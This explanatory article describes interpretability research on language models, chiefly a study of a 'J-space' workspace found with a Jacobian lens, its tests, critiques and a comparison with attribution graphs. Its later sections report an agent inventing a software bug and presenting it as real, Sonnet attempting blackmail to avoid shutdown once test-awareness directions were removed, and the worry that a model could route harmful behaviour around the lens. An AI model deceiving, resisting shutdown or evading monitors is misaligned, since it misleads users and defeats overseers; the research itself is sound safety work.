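Training transcoders also takes a lot of computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training one with 2 million features for Gemma 2, an open model with 2 billion parameters, would take about 210 hours on an H100, a chip widely used for AI. For the 9-billion-parameter version, a transcoder with 5 million features would take about 3,844 hours. Others can reuse a transcoder once it is trained. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a collaboration that included EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, have since replicated and extended the work.

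### Searching for a global workspace

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) started from global workspace theory, a neuroscientific account of how information in the brain becomes conscious. According to the theory, many specialised processors work in parallel, mostly in isolation and outside awareness. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to other processors. The workspace can hold only a little at a time, so contents compete to enter it. "Accessible" means available for speech, reasoning and deliberate control. Whether that is the same as subjective experience is disputed, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on it.

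They looked first for internal states that a model could put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the running sum h at one layer affects the final running sum, either at the same position or later in the text:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h.

Averaging over 1,000 prompts separates the model's general tendency to say a word from effects specific to one prompt. Combining J with the model's output weights gives one direction for each token in its vocabulary. Activity along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" at some point.

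A model has more tokens in its vocabulary than numbers in its running sum, so these directions can together describe almost any activation. The "J-space" is smaller because it includes only the activations that can be produced by adding up a few of the directions, usually no more than 25. To find the part of an activation that belongs to the J-space, the researchers search for the combination of a few directions that comes closest to the activation. That part never accounts for more than about 10% of the variation in activity.

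The J-space has a broad function, but it isn't a module in the usual sense because it doesn't consist of a specific set of units. Engineers therefore couldn't delete it by setting certain neurons to zero, and a localiser that ranks single units would probably miss it.

### Testing the predictions

The lens finds directions by their effect on what a model says, so it isn't surprising that they have that effect. Tests on words that the model never says are more informative. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". In the middle layers, the lens shows "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

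The researchers then swapped the activity along the "spider" and "ant" directions. For example, if an activation measured 5 along "spider" and 1 along "ant", they changed these values to 1 and 5 and left the rest of the activation unchanged. Sonnet's answer changed to "6". The "ant" direction is defined as the one that promotes the word "ant", so the change to "6" means later layers also used it as a step in reasoning.

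Gurnee and colleagues tried this exchange on 50 questions. The questions require the same kind of reasoning as the Dallas example, but the method doesn't require training a replacement model. The exchange produced the predicted answer in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and in 54% with Haiku 4.5. It may have worked because the "spider" direction already contained some "8", which the exchange removed. To check this, the researchers also exchanged the directions for the answers. Exchanging the animals took effect earlier, by about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the animal came before the number.

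They also represented concepts without the lens, by averaging activations, and split each representation into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. They then swapped only one part at a time.

| Test | Share of variance in the J-space | Success with the J-space part | Success with the remainder | Success with the remainder, J-space held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item the model has chosen | 6–7% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
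| Two-step questions | 10–15% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

Success in the first row means that the new item was among the model's five most likely outputs, and in the second that the new answer was the most likely output. In both tests, the smaller part of the representation produced most of the effect. The remainder's effect nearly disappeared when the researchers stopped the J-space from changing, so much of it also depended on the J-space.

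The theory also predicts broadcast, meaning that many processes can use the same content. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about capitals, languages and continents, and the answers changed to match China. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps (40%) worked. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words, so either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or the lens has the wrong directions for them.

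Finally, routine processing should not need the workspace. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" as Sonnet read a Spanish passage, it named French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In another test, Sonnet continued a text with line breaks at about the right width, although no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared and Sonnet answered "46". Changing those numbers changed the answer to "65". The same information seems to enter the J-space only when a task requires it.

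To test a wider range of tasks, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-space directions at every position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. Sonnet's scores on answering multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and finding answers in a passage hardly changed, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero when the band was widest. Its performance on mathematics problems dropped much less when it could write out its working, presumably because the written text then contained the intermediate results.

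The structural evidence is less complete. About 25 directions are typically active at once. When Sonnet read lists of unrelated words, only about six of those it had read were present at any time. When the words all came from a single category, nearly all 80 were present, including many it hadn't reached. A small set of attention heads seems to carry J-space content between positions. When the researchers planted a concept in Sonnet's activations, Sonnet reported it 54% of the time with these heads intact and 9% of the time with them disabled. Disabling random heads in the same layers did not reduce the rate.

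### Whether "workspace" adds anything

Anthropic invited much of the outside comment on the study. Its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes contributions from Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, during which the study changed partly in response to their questions. Their role was therefore closer to peer review than to independent replication. Hugging Face's explanatory article *J-Space* repeats a small example on an open model and concludes that the study doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

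Gurnee and colleagues concede that the resemblance to the brain is partial. The theory describes separate processors that compete to enter the workspace and receive its contents back through loops. The researchers found no clearly separate processors, and the broadcast they measured runs in one direction through the layers. They did find something like "ignition", the brain's abrupt commitment to one interpretation. When they blended two country names, early layers reflected the proportions of the mixture, but layers from about a third of the way through settled on one country. This measurement is more persuasive because it didn't use the lens. But many networks that sort inputs into categories could show a similar switch without a workspace.

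The brain theory has other problems as an explanation of the results. Gurnee and colleagues suggest defining "automatic" processing in a model as processing that doesn't depend on the J-space, which would make the prediction that automatic tasks don't need the J-space true by definition. The results also don't fit the everyday meaning of "automatic" very well. Anthropic's summary lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't involve the J-space, yet removing J-space content from Sonnet lowered its score on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, to well below that of the smaller Haiku. Most of the tasks on which Sonnet's performance held up involved choosing from material in front of it, and most of those on which it fell involved producing something new. That distinction describes the results about as well as the brain theory does, and doesn't require a theory of consciousness.

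One argument for the label is that it led to a prediction few people would otherwise have tested. If models reason with the same internal states they use for speech, teaching a model what it would say on reflection should change how it acts when nobody asks it to reflect. Gurnee and colleagues took unfinished tasks, added a question asking Haiku 4.5 to reflect, and trained it only on its reply. They then tested it without the question on cases where an agent had invented a software bug. Its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 means presenting the invention as real. Removing the directions for words such as "ethical" and "honestly" raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25.

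On a second test of deception, the same removal reversed less of the improvement and also made the untrained model worse, so the explanation is weaker for that test. Even the stronger result requires only that speech and silent reasoning share directions. The comparison with the brain helped the researchers decide what to measure, but a reader can reject it and still accept nearly all the measurements.

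### The two studies side by side

| | Attribution graphs | J-space |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviours covered | Nine case studies in Haiku, one prompt at a time | Fourteen tasks with J-space content removed, plus targeted tests |
| Exactness | Weighted steps leading to one output | A list of active words at each layer and position |
| Left unexplained | Error nodes and the choices made by attention | At least 90% of the variation in activity |
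| Human labelling | People name and group the features | Words come from the vocabulary, and people decide what they mean together |

The unexplained shares are not directly comparable. An error node marks computation that the transcoder failed to reproduce, but Gurnee and colleagues never set out to explain most of the activity outside the J-space. That activity may include most of what Sonnet does with grammar and formatting. The lens shows almost nothing readable in the first third of the layers, and the researchers don't know whether the workspace is absent there or the lens fails.

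For the Dallas prompt, a graph shows which features lead to Texas and how Texas combines with "capital". The lens might show "Texas" and "capital" in the middle layers, but as separate words, without showing how they are related. It also has no single direction for a concept that takes more than one token, so "prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection". However, the same lens works on any prompt, whereas researchers have to draw and interpret a new graph for each one. Each graph therefore explains a very small part of the model's behaviour, though it does so very precisely.

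Both approaches depend on human judgement, though at different points. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature meant "ends in 5" when it meant "6 plus 9", even though researchers can check an addition feature on every two-digit sum. The lens produces words, but someone still has to interpret them. As Sonnet processed a scenario in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, the lens showed "leverage" and "threat", and also "fake" and "fictional". Gurnee and colleagues took the last two as signs that Sonnet recognised a test. Their interpretation is supported by what happened when they removed a set of directions for words like these: Sonnet attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before.

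A graph would be a poor way to make that discovery, because it starts from a word the model is about to produce, and Sonnet normally produced nothing suspicious. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a model might practise a harmful behaviour until it no longer passes through the J-space, much as Sonnet breaks lines at the right width without any number appearing there. The lens could then miss the behaviour. A graph drawn from the harmful output might still show some of the steps, if someone had noticed the output and the steps didn't depend mainly on attention.
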